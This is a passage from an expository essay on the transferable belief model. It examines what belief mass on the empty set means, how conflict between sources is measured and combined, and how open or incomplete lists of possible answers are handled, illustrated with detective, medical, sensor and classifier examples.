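*The Dynamic of Belief in the Transferable Belief Model and Specialization-Generalization Matrices* uses order-independence to argue for the conjunctive rule. Klawonn and Smets assume that new evidence can move mass only from a set to its subsets, and they require that the order in which the agent combines evidence and rules out answers make no difference. Only the conjunctive rule meets both conditions. Yager's rule and Dubois and Prade's fail the first, since they move mass that doctor A put on {meningitis} to a larger set. But this is reasonable when a contradiction has shown that one of the doctors is wrong. In effect the agent withdraws an earlier claim, which Klawonn and Smets treat as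 a separate kind of change.

Smets's voter example shows that no single treatment of conflict is always right. After candidates a and b die, 13 of the 100 voters have nobody left on their lists. If those 13 hand in blank ballots, candidate c could get at most 65 per cent of the vote. Smets also considers a country where they must vote for a candidate. The pollster then knows only that they will choose c, d or e, which matches Yager and Kohlas's conditioning, and c could get as much as 78 per cent.

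In other cases, treating the conflict as ignorance gives the wrong answer. If the attacker sees that post 2 is empty, then soldier S3 isn't the guard, so normalising is correct. Yager and Kohlas's rule would instead move S3's mass of 1/3 to {1, 3}.

Pichon and Denœux offer a different argument for the conjunctive rule. They break a mass function down into elementary pieces of evidence, each of which supports one set and leaves the rest of its mass on the whole frame. The neighbour's evidence is one such piece, and its weight is 0.3, the share of its mass left on the whole frame. When two witnesses both say "a man", the conjunctive rule multiplies their weights. Pichon and Denœux prove that this rule is the least committed of all the rules that combine weights set by set and let a source with no information change nothing.

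Their proof covers only mass functions that put some mass on the whole frame, which Zadeh's doctors don't. They consider this restriction unimportant in practice, because one can always discount a source by a tiny amount. That is right for the conjunctive rule, where discounting both doctors by 0.01 per cent changes the mass on a tumour only from 0.0001 to 0.000102. But after normalisation, the same discount changes it from 1 to 0.34.

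The result doesn't show that an agent should refuse to normalise, because normalisation isn't among the rules that Pichon and Denœux compare. The least commitment principle even seems to favour it. One mass function is less committed than another if it gives every set at least as much plausibility, and normalising raises every non-zero plausibility. By that standard, an agent with all its mass on the empty set is as committed as possible, although it believes nothing. Klawonn and Smets avoid this preference for normalising only by assuming that mass moves only to subsets, and they say that their conclusions still hold if one normalises afterwards.

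## What does belief assigned to the empty set mean?

What a detective should do with a mass of 0.42 on the empty set depends on what that number means. Many writers say that the transferable belief model assumes an open world, and that m(∅) is the belief that the true answer is missing from the frame. Powell, Roberts and Marshall, in *Pitfalls for recursive iteration in set based fusion*, give the example of a weather forecaster who has considered only wind, snow and rain. Mass on the empty set then stands for weather the forecaster left out, such as sun. Martin (2017), in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, reports that Smets interpreted the mass as an unexpected hypothesis. Dambreville, in *An Interpretation of Belief Functions by means of a Probabilistic Multi-modal Logic*, presents the model as a typical case of the open-world hypothesis, but adds that one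 can still treat the mass as conflict.

### Smets's two explanations

Smets's 1992 paper on unnormalised beliefs mostly defends the view that m(∅) measures the amount of contradiction in the agent's evidence. The common open-world summary has some basis, because the paper starts by linking unnormalised beliefs to an open-world setting. But Smets then builds the frame from a formal language, with one possible world for each way of making its sentences true or false. The actual world is therefore in the frame by definition, so no answer can be missing. Mass still reaches the empty set whenever the agent rules out answers that earlier evidence supported. Smets adds only a short section on frames that people draw up by listing the answers they can think of.

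In the 2000 survey, Smets mentions both an incomplete frame and conflict between sources as explanations for m(∅), but discusses only conflict. Anyone who reads m(∅) as contradiction has to explain why bel(A) can stay below 1 after you learn for certain that A is true. Smets answers that bel measures justified support. If one person testifies to A, another testifies to not-A, and you trust both completely, then m(∅) is 1 and your evidence as a whole supports neither claim. He compares this state to conditioning on an event of probability zero, for which probability theory has no natural answer either.

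The common summary also seems to fit practice badly. *Generalized Evidence Theory* (Deng, 2014) reports that, to Deng's knowledge, people who applied the model still assumed a closed world.

### Five explanations for one number

The neighbour says that the killer is a man and the taxi driver says that it is a woman. The literature offers several ways to understand the resulting 0.42, and they call for different actions:

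| Reading | What the 0.42 reflects | What the detective should do |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The evidence supports incompatible claims | Recheck the masses for both witnesses |
| Weight of conflict | The same contradiction, on a scale that adds up | Keep a running total as witnesses come forward |
| Unreliable source | One of the witnesses is wrong | Discount that witness |
| Missing answer | The killer isn't on the list | Extend the frame |
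| Different objects | The witnesses saw two different events | Split the evidence into two inquiries |

A missing suspect is a poor explanation for the conflict here, because an unlisted killer would still be a man or a woman, and the witnesses would still contradict each other.

Smets says that Shafer had already called this mass the "weight of conflict" in 1976. Martin gives Shafer's measure as −ln(1 − m(∅)), which is infinite for complete contradiction. Its advantage is that the weights from successive combinations can be added, even if the detective normalises each time. Combining the neighbour's and the driver's testimony gives a weight of 0.54, and adding the shopkeeper, who also says "a woman", gives another 0.28. The total, 0.82, is the weight for the mass of 0.56 that the empty set receives when all three testimonies are combined without normalisation.

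If an unreliable source is to blame, the detective needs to know which one. Martin proposes a way to estimate reliability when there are no past cases to learn it from. First, measure how far each source's mass function is from the others, using a distance that counts two sets as closer the more members they share. A source with average distance c from the rest then gets the reliability

$$\alpha = (1 - c^{\lambda})^{1/\lambda},$$

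where the user chooses λ. For the neighbour, the driver and the shopkeeper, the average distances are 0.60, 0.36 and 0.33. Martin illustrates the formula with λ = 2 and λ = 1/2. The first gives the three witnesses reliabilities of 0.80, 0.93 and 0.94, and the second gives them 0.05, 0.16 and 0.18, so the choice of λ matters more than the testimony does. The neighbour also comes last in both cases simply for being outnumbered, which is a good reason for distrust only if most witnesses are usually right.

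### Matching reports to objects

Conflict can also show that two reports concern different things. Smets (1999), in *Practical Uses of Belief Functions*, describes a machine that has broken down and four sensors that each point to one faulty component:

| Sensor | Component | Mass on that component | Mass on the whole frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | C1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | C2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
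| 4 | C2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If only one component has failed, all four reports concern the same fault. Sensors 1 and 2 together support C1 to degree 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.94, and sensors 3 and 4 support C2 to degree 0.96. The mass on the empty set is the product, 0.90. If two components have failed, some sensors may be reporting on one and some on the other. Smets follows a method that Johan Schubert proposed in 1995, which is to try different groupings and add up the conflict inside each group:

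| Grouping | Conflict in each group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 together | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1, 2, 3 / 4 | 0.56 / 0 | 0.56 |
| 1, 3 / 2, 4 | 0.42 / 0.72 | 1.14 |
| 1, 4 / 2, 3 | 0.63 / 0.48 | 1.11 |
| 1, 2 / 3, 4 | 0 / 0 | 0 |

The last grouping removes the conflict, so the best explanation is that C1 and C2 have both failed.

Ayoun and Smets (2001) applied the idea to detecting submarines, where the navy knows neither how many submarines there are nor which sensor has detected which one. They used the conflict to settle both questions. Ristic and Smets (2006) extended this work to successive reports about the identity of military targets. They scored each way of matching reports to targets by its plausibility, which is directly related to the conflict.

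The conflict alone can't determine the number of objects, because putting each sensor in its own group also brings the total to zero, and would imply four faults. The method therefore needs a preference for fewer objects, or a level of conflict that the user will tolerate. Adding the masses is also questionable, since the total can exceed 1, the maximum for a mass. By that total, one fault (0.90) looks better than pairing sensor 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 (1.14). Adding Shafer's weights instead reverses the order, with 2.33 for one fault and 1.82 for the two pairs.

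### Points that fit no cluster

Evidential clustering also uses the empty set, but without any conflict between sources. Clustering algorithms group data points by similarity, without labelled examples. Evidential clustering gives each point a mass function over sets of clusters, so a point can belong partly to one cluster, partly to an undecided pair, and partly to none (the empty set).

In *Explainable Evidential Clustering*, Lopes de Souza, Bakhti and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with 100 points drawn from two normal distributions, centred at (3, 5) and (5, 3), plus two outliers at (2, 2) and (6, 6). Each outlier is equally far from the two centres, as is a point midway between the centres at (4, 4), so a method that only gives probabilities of belonging to each cluster would give all three points about one half for each. Evidential clustering instead puts most of the mass for points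 in the middle on the pair of clusters, and most of the mass for the outliers on the empty set. The rest of the paper, which builds decision trees to explain a clustering, excludes the empty set.

Wu, Liu and Tang (2020), in *A new approach for generation of generalized basic probability assignment*, also derive m(∅) directly from data. For each class and each measurement, they draw a triangle that peaks at the class average and falls almost to zero at the lowest and highest values in the training data. A new case has a height on each triangle, and m(∅) is one minus the greatest of these heights.

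They demonstrate the method on surgery patients from a study that ran from 1958 to 1970, classified by whether they lived at least five more years. A patient whose operation took place before 1958 lies outside both triangles and gets m(∅) = 1, and Wu and colleagues suggest treating such cases as an unknown class. But the two classes already cover every patient, because someone who had surgery in 1957 either lived at least five more years or didn't. The training data contain no similar patient, and the model already represents that kind of ignorance by putting the mass on the whole frame.

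### Sources that agree

The contradiction reading faces a harder test when sources agree. Suppose an expert puts 0.5 on a and 0.5 on b, and a second expert with distinct evidence does exactly the same. The conjunctive rule gives 0.25 to a, 0.25 to b and 0.5 to the empty set. That is more than the 0.42 that the neighbour and the driver produced by contradicting each other. With n such experts,

$$m(\emptyset) = 1 - 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n,$$

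which is 0.75 for three experts and about 0.998 for ten, although all ten hold the same opinion.

Smets could attribute the 0.998 to a contradiction within each expert's opinion, half of which supports a and half b, but a single expert has m(∅) = 0. The mass on ∅ also grows with each added expert, while the balance between a and b stays the same. Dempster's starting point explains the 0.998 better. He treats a mass of 0.5 on a as the probability that the expert's evidence establishes a. To avoid contradiction, all ten experts would need evidence for the same answer, which has a probability of only 1 in 512 if they are independent. So the mass on ∅ shows how badly the independence assumption fits the experts, and is little evidence of whether they disagree.

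Martin uses "auto-conflict" for the mass that the empty set receives when a source is combined with itself, and shows that this mass never falls as the combination continues. Powell and colleagues illustrate this with a forecast that repeatedly gives 0.9 to snow and 0.1 to rain. The empty set holds 0.65 after ten rounds and 0.93 after 25. Normalising creates a different problem, because a forecast of 0.55 for snow and 0.45 for rain becomes 99 per cent certainty of snow after 23 rounds. That would be right for 23 distinct pieces of evidence that each slightly favoured snow, but it is wrong if the same reading arrives 23 times, a case to which neither the normalised nor the unnormalised rule applies.

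The mass m(∅) tends to 1 when many sources are combined, whether or not anything is wrong, so it is unreliable as an alarm for strong disagreement. *A belief combination rule for a large number of sources* (2018) attributes the idea of using it this way to Smets. *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm* starts from the same problem and looks for a way to keep the alarm meaningful.

### Measuring disagreement

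Deng describes a remedy that Weiru Liu proposed in 2006. It uses m(∅) from the conjunctive rule and the largest difference between the two sources' pignistic probabilities for any set. The sources count as conflicting only if both values exceed a threshold.

Another approach questions the multiplication itself. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* (2003) recommends that, when the independence of the sources is doubtful, one should choose a combination with as little conflict as possible. The two experts can then always agree, with a paired with a and b with b, and the empty set gets nothing. Here are both approaches applied to four pairs of sources:

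| Sources | m(∅) when multiplied | Largest difference in betting probability | Lowest possible m(∅) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts, each split evenly between a and b | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Neighbour and taxi driver | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Zadeh's two doctors | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One source certain of a, one ignorant about three answers | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

Liu's two numbers give the right result for the first and last rows, since one of them is zero in each row. The neighbour and the driver conflict if the threshold is 0.4 but not if it is 0.5. Deng notes that no threshold suits every case, so the choice is subjective. Ranking the four pairs by the lowest possible m(∅) gives a sensible order without a threshold.

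Martin sets out conditions that any measure of conflict should meet, including that a source should have no conflict with itself and that two sources should have none if one is included in the other. Martin then builds a measure to satisfy these conditions, but its results depend on how inclusion is defined. Under the looser of Martin's two definitions, one source is included in another if every set it assigns belief to lies inside at least one set the other assigns belief to. If one source assigns 0.99 to a and 0.01 to b, and another assigns 0.01 to a and 0.99 to b, each is included in the other, so the measure gives them zero conflict even though they disagree almost completely. Under the stricter definition, it gives them 0.49.

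Sébastien Destercke and Thomas Burger arrived at conditions that Martin considers very similar. They make no assumption about how the sources depend on each other, and start with plain sets, which conflict if they have no member in common. Milan Daniel separates the conflict between two belief functions from the internal conflict of each one. One of Daniel's measures of internal conflict is 1 minus the plausibility of the most plausible single answer. That is 0.5 for each evenly split expert, and 0 for the neighbour and the driver. The experts' conflict of 0.5 therefore comes from their own divided opinions, while the witnesses' conflict of 0.42 comes from their disagreement with each other.

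One of Smets's last papers, "Analyzing the Combination of Conflicting Belief Functions", appeared in *Information Fusion* in 2007. Smets describes it in his annotated list as a critical survey of methods for handling the conflict that conjunctive combination can produce. Wu and colleagues credit Smets and Kennes with arguing that a new combination rule is the wrong response to a broken sensor.

### Generalised evidence theory

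Deng tries to remove the ambiguity by giving the empty set a single meaning. In generalised evidence theory, mass on the empty set stands for answers outside the frame, and each source assigns that mass before the sources are combined. Deng's main example is an air force that knows of three types of enemy fighter, A, B and C, but not of a secret fourth, D. When a D flies past, one radar may report an A and another a C.

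The conflict that arises during combination is a separate quantity, K, which is the total of all products whose sets don't overlap. Deng's rule is

$$m(\emptyset) = m_1(\emptyset)\,m_2(\emptyset), \qquad m(A) = \frac{1 - m(\emptyset)}{1 - K} \sum_{B \cap C = A} m_1(B)\,m_2(C) \ \text{ for } A \neq \emptyset,$$

except that all the mass goes to the empty set if K is 1. In one of Deng's examples, the first source puts 0.2 on a, 0.2 on b and 0.6 on the empty set. The second puts 0.2 on a, 0.1 on {b, c} and 0.7 on the empty set.

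| Rule | a | b | ∅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| Deng | 0.387 | 0.193 | 0.42 |
| Amended version of Deng's rule | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.875 |

Both sources indicate that the answer is probably outside the frame, yet Deng's rule makes this less likely than either source does. If ten sources each put 0.9 on the empty set, the rule would give it only 0.35. Jiang and Zhan (2017), in *A modified combination rule in generalized evidence theory*, object that the rule fails even when the sources clearly indicate an answer outside the frame. Their amendment, which Wu and colleagues set out, treats agreement on the empty set like agreement on any other answer and rescales everything together. This amounts to Dempster's rule with "none of the listed answers" added to the frame. In the example, it gives the empty set 0.875, so the two sources reinforce each other.

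Neither version helps with the secret fighter. If the radars start with no mass on the empty set, both rules reduce to Dempster's rule, and conflict between a report of A and a report of C is not treated as evidence for D. The only exception is total conflict, when Deng's rule moves all the mass to the empty set. The theory separates belief in a missing answer from conflict only by requiring the sources to supply that belief, and a radar with no information about D has no basis for doing so.

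### The same masses from different causes

The choice between these readings usually depends on facts not represented in the masses. Suppose the neighbour's evidence again puts 0.7 on {Phil, Tom} and 0.3 on the whole frame. The new evidence could be camera footage that clears both men, or DNA on the weapon that proves the killer is a woman. Either way, it puts all its mass on {Ann}, and the conjunctive rule leaves 0.7 on the empty set and 0.3 on {Ann}.

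The detective should respond differently in the two cases. After the footage, an unlisted man is a good explanation, because the neighbour could still be right. After the DNA result, an unlisted man cannot explain the conflict, and the neighbour was either wrong or talking about something else. But both cases combine the same two mass functions, so every measure of conflict is the same. The neighbour said "a man", but the set {Phil, Tom} records only which listed suspects fit that description.

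More reports can narrow the choice but seldom settle it. The four sensors would give the same readings if two components had failed, or if sensors 1 and 2 were faulty and only C2 had failed. Smets prefers the explanation with two failures because he assumes that all four sensors are highly reliable. Martin advises deciding which assumptions one can or must make, then picking a combination rule to match. People who build working systems do something similar. For example, *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022) lists uncertainty about which object a report concerns, conflict between sources, and ignorance of the possible identities as separate problems to solve.

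An agent can also add the competing explanations to the frame, so that each can receive mass. If the detective adds the question of whether there was one killing or two, the neighbour and the driver can both be right, and the 0.42 moves from the empty set to "two killings". If the detective instead adds the question of whether each witness is reliable, the 0.42 supports the claim that at least one of them isn't. The 0.42 doesn't determine which question to add, but the second is the sensible one here because there is only one body at the scene.

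## Can a list of possibilities be treated as complete?

The detective can add "two killings" or "an unreliable witness" to the frame because both are easy to describe, but a killer nobody has thought of is harder to add. How much this matters depends on whether the frame is generated by a language or simply listed, the two kinds Smets distinguishes.

### Two kinds of frame

Suppose the detective generates the frame from the sentences "Phil did it", "Tom did it" and "Ann did it". Each is true or false, which makes eight combinations, one of which must match the facts. If the detective knows that the culprit acted alone, the four combinations with several culprits drop out. The remaining possibilities are that Phil did it, that Tom did it, that Ann did it, and that all three sentences are false. The detective gets this fourth possibility without having to think of another suspect. Ruling it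 out, which gives the three-suspect frame used so far, takes evidence, for example that nobody else was in the house.

More often, people simply list the answers they can think of. Such a list belongs to one person at one time, and by using it the person accepts, perhaps wrongly, that the true answer is on it. Smets treats this as conditioning that happens without anyone announcing it. Let U be the set of unlisted answers, and let bel be the belief function that the person could have held over the full set. If that function has no mass on the empty set, conditioning on the list leaves

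$$m(\emptyset) = bel(U).$$

A colleague who knows that George, the gardener, could also have entered the house would take the neighbour's "a man" to put 0.7 on {Phil, Tom, George} and 0.3 on all four suspects. Removing George by conditioning leaves 0.7 on {Phil, Tom}, 0.3 on the three remaining suspects together and nothing on the empty set. These are exactly the detective's masses, so a list can be incomplete without any mass falling on the empty set. If the colleague also has a letter that implicates George alone, and trusts it to degree 0.2, conditioning moves that 0.2 to the empty set, because only evidence that exclusively supports unlisted answers ends up there.

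This account starts from a belief function that the person with the short list can't hold. Smets himself acknowledges that nobody can express a belief about a world they don't conceive of. A detective who has never heard of George can't read the letter as evidence against him, and can only notice that it fits none of the three suspects.

### Adding "none of these"

Defenders of the closed world reply that an incomplete list is a mistake to correct. Denœux (2026), in *Uncertainty modelling in AI and engineering*, starts from a question with exactly one correct answer and defines the frame as the set of all its possible answers.

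Pichon explains how to correct a list that turns out to be too short. An analyst expects an attack on one of two cities or three military bases, and assigns a mass of 0.6 to "city 1 or base 3" and 0.4 to "city 1 or city 2". The analyst then learns that a third city is also a possible target. The earlier evidence had no bearing on city 3, so the analyst adds city 3 to both sets and leaves the masses unchanged. The result is the least committed mass function that would reduce to the old one if city 3 were ruled out.

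The detective can do the same with a residual element N, "none of the listed suspects". If N joins every set, the neighbour's evidence puts 0.7 on {Phil, Tom, N} and the driver's puts 0.6 on {Ann, N}. Combining them gives the old masses on larger sets:

| Mass | Set in the three-suspect frame | Set in the frame with N |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | ∅ | {N} |
| 0.28 | {Phil, Tom} | {Phil, Tom, N} |
| 0.18 | {Ann} | {Ann, N} |
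| 0.12 | {Phil, Tom, Ann} | {Phil, Tom, Ann, N} |

Sets that have nothing else in common now share N, so the conflict becomes belief in an unlisted killer. This reproduces the open-world reading of m(∅) inside a complete frame. But because every set now contains N, the belief that the killer is Phil, Tom or Ann is 0, and it would stay at 0 after any number of witnesses like these. Someone who reads the 0.42 as belief in a stranger and still reports a belief of 0.28 in "Phil or Tom" is taking the neighbour's words to allow for strangers in the first calculation but not in the second.

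The belief of 0.42 in a stranger is also spurious for these two witnesses, since a stranger is a man or a woman too. If the detective splits N into an unlisted man and an unlisted woman, the neighbour's set becomes {Phil, Tom, unlisted man} and the driver's becomes {Ann, unlisted woman}. These sets share no element, so the 0.42 goes back to the empty set. A single residual element completes the list, but it can't represent evidence about the killer's sex because it doesn't separate men from women.

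The detective can also treat completeness as a claim that needs its own evidence. Suppose a camera covers the only door and shows no stranger, and the detective trusts it to degree 0.9. This puts a mass of 0.9 on {Phil, Tom, Ann} and 0.1 on the enlarged frame. Combining this with the neighbour's testimony gives "Phil or Tom" a belief of 0.63 and a stranger a plausibility of 0.1. The belief in "Phil or Tom" would be 0.7 with full trust in the camera, as on the closed-world reading, and 0 with no trust in it, as on the open-world reading.

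### What can count as evidence for an unlisted answer?

This works for a stranger because the detective knows roughly what strangers are like. The argument for an open world is stronger when nobody knows what the residual element contains, because it is unclear how evidence could bear on it except by ruling out everything else.

Bayesians face the same difficulty. Their probabilities have to add up to one over a complete list, so a careful Bayesian includes a "catch-all" hypothesis that none of the listed ones is true. Suppose the detective gives each suspect a prior probability of 0.3 and the catch-all 0.1, then finds a knife of a rare make at the scene. The probability of finding it is 0.10 if Phil is guilty and 0.01 if Tom or Ann is. Writing λ for the probability of finding it if someone else is guilty, Bayes's rule gives

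$$P(\text{Phil} \mid \text{knife}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.10}{0.3 \times 0.10 + 2 \times 0.3 \times 0.01 + 0.1\lambda} = \frac{0.03}{0.036 + 0.1\lambda}.$$

The answer is 0.81 when λ is 0.01 and 0.22 when λ is 1. The detective could estimate λ for an ordinary stranger from how many people in the town own such a knife, but has no basis for estimating it for an explanation nobody has conceived of. Among the listed suspects, Phil remains ten times as likely as Tom whatever λ is.

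Unlike a Bayesian, who has to make up a number, someone using belief functions can decline to choose λ. The residual element then keeps a plausibility of 1 and, as described above, no listed suspect gains any belief until there is some evidence that the list is complete.

Fioretti (2023), in *Sherlock Holmes Doesn't Play Dice*, rejects the residual element. The paper is about "unknown unknowns" such as the 2008 financial crisis, which Fioretti thinks nobody had conceived of beforehand. Fioretti calls defining one residual event to cover them all an "easy but illusory solution", because it lets an investigator put awkward clues out of sight. The paper therefore doesn't assume that every set of possibilities has a complement, so "none of the above" is no longer an event. Instead, it uses the amount of conflicting evidence to measure the fear that something unimagined may happen. Fioretti reasons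 that conflict shows that people's current picture of causes is failing, and that people who have just seen something unthinkable expect more such events.

This is plausible as a description of when investigators start looking for new explanations, but it has several problems as a measure. Fioretti gives the empty set a degree of belief of its own, equal to m(∅), whereas Smets leaves it out of every belief. If one can believe to degree 0.42 that the answer is not on the list, the empty set looks very much like a residual event. Conflict is also a poor guide to missing answers. If the killer is an unlisted man, the neighbour's testimony is true and causes no conflict. The two evenly divided experts, on the other hand, produced a conflict of 0.5 although they agreed.

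Fioretti also expects m(∅) to shrink to zero by the end of a detective story. Under the conjunctive rule, which Fioretti adopts for open worlds, m(∅) can never decrease, because the intersection of the empty set with any set is empty. To reduce it, Holmes would have to discard some of the evidence or start again with a new frame, and the theory has no rule for when to do that.

Fioretti's claim that probability theory can't express this kind of doubt is also too strong. The catch-all expresses it, but probability theory provides no reason for choosing any particular value of λ.

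### Sources with different lists

Fabrice Janez and Alain Appriou, who worked on combining sensor data at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, studied a more tractable problem, in which each source's list is incomplete but the lists together cover every answer. *Théorie de l'Evidence et cadres de discernement non exhaustifs* gives several reasons why lists can be incomplete. A new disease may appear after someone has built a diagnostic system. An organisation may reuse an old system for a new problem to save money. Some sensors can't tell certain objects apart, and sometimes nobody has training examples for one class of object.

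When the true answer is missing from a source's list, the source's evidence goes to the listed answers that resemble it in whatever the source measures. A track is closer in width to an ordinary road than a motorway is, but it may not be closer in surface. Janez and Appriou put no mass on the empty set in this case, because they reserve that for answers missing from every list.

A later paper on the same problem gives an example of what goes wrong. Classifier A has learned to recognise two species of iris, Setosa and Versicolor. Classifier B has learned Versicolor and Virginica. Suppose both examine a Virginica, and A assigns 0.9 to Versicolor and 0.1 to Setosa, while B assigns 0.8 to Virginica and 0.2 to Versicolor. Dempster's rule then makes Versicolor certain, because it is the only species both classifiers have learned.

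Janez and Appriou discuss three remedies. The most cautious, which they credit to Smets, adds the species missing from a source's list to every set that source gives mass to, as Pichon's analyst did with the third city. A's 0.1 on Setosa moves to {Setosa, Virginica} and its 0.9 to {Versicolor, Virginica}. Another uses known resemblances between species. If Virginica looks more like Versicolor than like Setosa, only A's mass on Versicolor moves to {Versicolor, Virginica}, and B's mass on Versicolor likewise moves to {Setosa, Versicolor}.

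The third keeps the sets unchanged and rescales one source's plausibilities so that both sources give the shared answers the same total. Here that means multiplying B's figures by 4.5, which gives Virginica 3.6, compared with 0.9 for Versicolor and 0.1 for Setosa. Only the ratios matter, so a figure above 1 is not a problem. Janez and Appriou (1998) returned to this kind of correction in *Theory of evidence and non-exhaustive frames of discernment*.

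With the plausibilities rescaled to add up to one, the results are:

| Method | Setosa | Versicolor | Virginica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule on the original sets | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Add every missing species | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Add only the species that look alike | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Correct the plausibilities | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.78 |

All three remedies identify the flower, but each has a drawback. Adding every missing species blurs distinctions that a classifier had drawn well. Using resemblances requires somebody to judge them correctly. Correcting the plausibilities gives figures for single answers only, so it doesn't measure how far the evidence supports a combined answer such as "Versicolor or Virginica".

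### Full negation

The iris classifiers come from *FNBT*, in which He, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy they call full negation. They first check whether one source supports a set that overlaps none of the sets the other source supports. If so, they treat the problem as open-world and pool the answers that have some mass from either source. They then read each mass as a denial of the same source's other answers. For classifier A, "Setosa" means "not Versicolor", which in the pooled list is {Setosa, Virginica}. Finally, they apply Dempster's rule as usual.

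For classifiers with different lists, this is Smets's cautious remedy in other words. He and colleagues tested it on three small public datasets of 150 irises, 210 seeds and 178 wines, each with three classes. They trained one source on the first class and half of the second, and another on the third class and the other half of the second. Each measured attribute supplied a mass function, and Dempster's rule combined these within each source. The methods differ in how they then combine the two sources. These are the percentages of test items that each method classified correctly:

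| Method | Irises | Seeds | Wines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 33.3 | 33.3 | 38.9 |
| Conjunctive rule, with the empty set as a possible verdict | 33.3 | 21.4 | 27.8 |
| A 2025 method that adjusts conflicting evidence first | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Full negation, choosing the most plausible class | 93.3 | 83.3 | 86.1 |

On the irises, Dempster's rule assigned every flower to the shared species, as in the example above, and classified about a third of them correctly. Full negation made two mistakes on about 30 test flowers, both on Virginica. In a separate test on the seeds, choosing the class with the largest mass instead of the one with the highest plausibility reduced accuracy from 86.7 to 70.5 per cent.

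The large gap between the methods doesn't count against the transferable belief model, although He and colleagues suggest it does. A user who knew that the two lists differed would have enlarged them in Smets's way before combining and got the same masses as full negation. The experiment shows how badly any rule does without that step. It also includes no flower from outside the three species. The world is open for each classifier separately but closed for the two together, so the results don't bear on answers that nobody has listed.

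He and colleagues also state that after the transformation every set from one source overlaps every set from the other, so no conflict remains. This is true when the sources share only one answer, as in their experiments, but not in general. If one source's list is a, b and c and the other's is b, c and d, the first source's b becomes {b, d} and the second source's c becomes {a, c}, and these sets do not overlap. Keeping this conflict is a strength of the method, since b and c are on both lists and the sources disagree about them.

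### What did the doctors deny?

He and colleagues present Zadeh's two doctors as a case their method resolves. The method changes both doctor A's "meningitis" and doctor B's "concussion" to "not a tumour", that is, {meningitis, concussion}. They use masses of 0.9 and 0.1. With Zadeh's original 0.99 and 0.01, combining the transformed masses puts 0.9801 on {meningitis, concussion}, 0.0099 on meningitis alone, 0.0099 on concussion alone and 0.0001 on a tumour. No mass falls on the empty set, and the result matches what most people expect.

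Reading "Setosa" as "not Versicolor" is fair to a classifier that has never seen a Virginica, because it could only compare the two species it knew. It is less clear that the doctors meant their reports this way, since doctor A had all three diseases on the list. If doctor A gave concussion no mass because a scan excluded it, full negation raises the plausibility of concussion from 0 to 1 and lowers doctor A's belief in meningitis from 0.99 to 0. He et al. describe an answer without mass as impossible according to the source, and then extend the source's sets to include it. That extension contradicts doctor A's report if concussion was impossible, and if doctor A never considered concussion, the zero wasn't a judgement that it was impossible.

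The method is also unstable. If each doctor gives the other's diagnosis a one-in-a-million chance of being right, every set overlaps some set from the other source. He and colleagues would then classify the case as closed-world and apply Dempster's rule, which gives a tumour a probability of 0.98. If each doctor gives the other's diagnosis no chance at all, full negation applies and gives 0.0001. Dempster's rule at least moves smoothly towards its odd answer as that chance shrinks.

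In *Open World Dempster-Shafer Theory/The Transferable Belief Model with Intervals*, a practitioner's guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Skau, Bowers and colleagues (2025) interpret such reports differently. They let a source put mass on "not these" as well as on "these", where "not these" includes answers missing from the list. They retell Zadeh's story with two weather forecasters and a list of rain, snow and hail. One forecaster puts 0.9 on "neither snow nor hail" and 0.1 on "not hail". The other puts 0.9 on "neither rain nor snow" and 0.1 on "not rain". Combining the two reports puts 0.99 on weather that is none of the three. Sleet, which wasn't on the list, then has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1.

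Skau and colleagues thus avoid being certain of an unlikely answer by believing almost fully in weather that neither forecaster mentioned. For another version of the story, they suggest the simpler repair of listing all eight combinations of rain, snow and hail, since several kinds of weather can occur at once. The detective's eight combinations of three sentences are constructed the same way.

The outcome for Zadeh's doctors depends on what one takes a diagnosis to deny:

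| What doctor A's "meningitis" denies | Combined masses |
|---|---|
| Tumour, concussion and every unlisted disease | Tumour 1 (after normalisation) |
| Tumour and concussion | Unlisted disease 0.9999, {tumour, unlisted disease} 0.0001 |
| Tumour | {meningitis, concussion} 0.9801, meningitis 0.0099, concussion 0.0099, tumour 0.0001 |

The doctors' numbers are the same in every row. To choose between the rows, the hospital has to ask each doctor which diseases they considered.

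### Bets that ignore the conflict

A large m(∅) ought to make the hospital or the detective ask such questions. It doesn't affect their immediate decisions, though, because the pignistic formula divides by 1 − m(∅), which removes the conflict. The hospital treats Zadeh's patient for a tumour whether or not it normalises. After the neighbour's and the driver's testimony, a detective who keeps the conflict and one who normalises both give Ann 0.379 and each man 0.310. For Ann, the first calculates (0.18 + 0.04)/0.58, and the second adds 0.310 and 0.069. The two would accept the same bets on the three suspects, however anyone divided up the options. So bets under many different lists of options can reveal ordinary degrees of belief, but they reveal only the normalised masses, not m(∅). The detective's m(∅) of 0.42 can still affect later calculations, for instance if the detective discounts the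 combined evidence.

One way to bring it back is to allow a bet on "none of these". If that option receives the whole conflict, its price is 0.42, with 0.22 for Ann and 0.18 for each man. These prices are right only if conflict means that the true answer is missing from the list. Under the same policy, the hospital would price a bet on "an unlisted disease" at 0.9999. Two experts who each split their belief evenly between the same two answers would price "neither" at 0.5, even though they agree.

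The detective could instead extend both testimonies to unlisted men and women and then normalise. That leaves 0.483 on "Phil, Tom or a stranger", 0.310 on "Ann or a stranger" and 0.207 on all four options. The fair price of a bet on "none of the three" is then 0.161 + 0.155 + 0.052, or about 0.37. This figure comes from splitting each mass equally among its options, not from the conflict between the witnesses. Adding the camera on the only door, which is 0.9 reliable, cuts the price to 0.037. Offering the bet is still worthwhile because it makes the detective state how complete the list is, though it doesn't show how badly the witnesses disagree.

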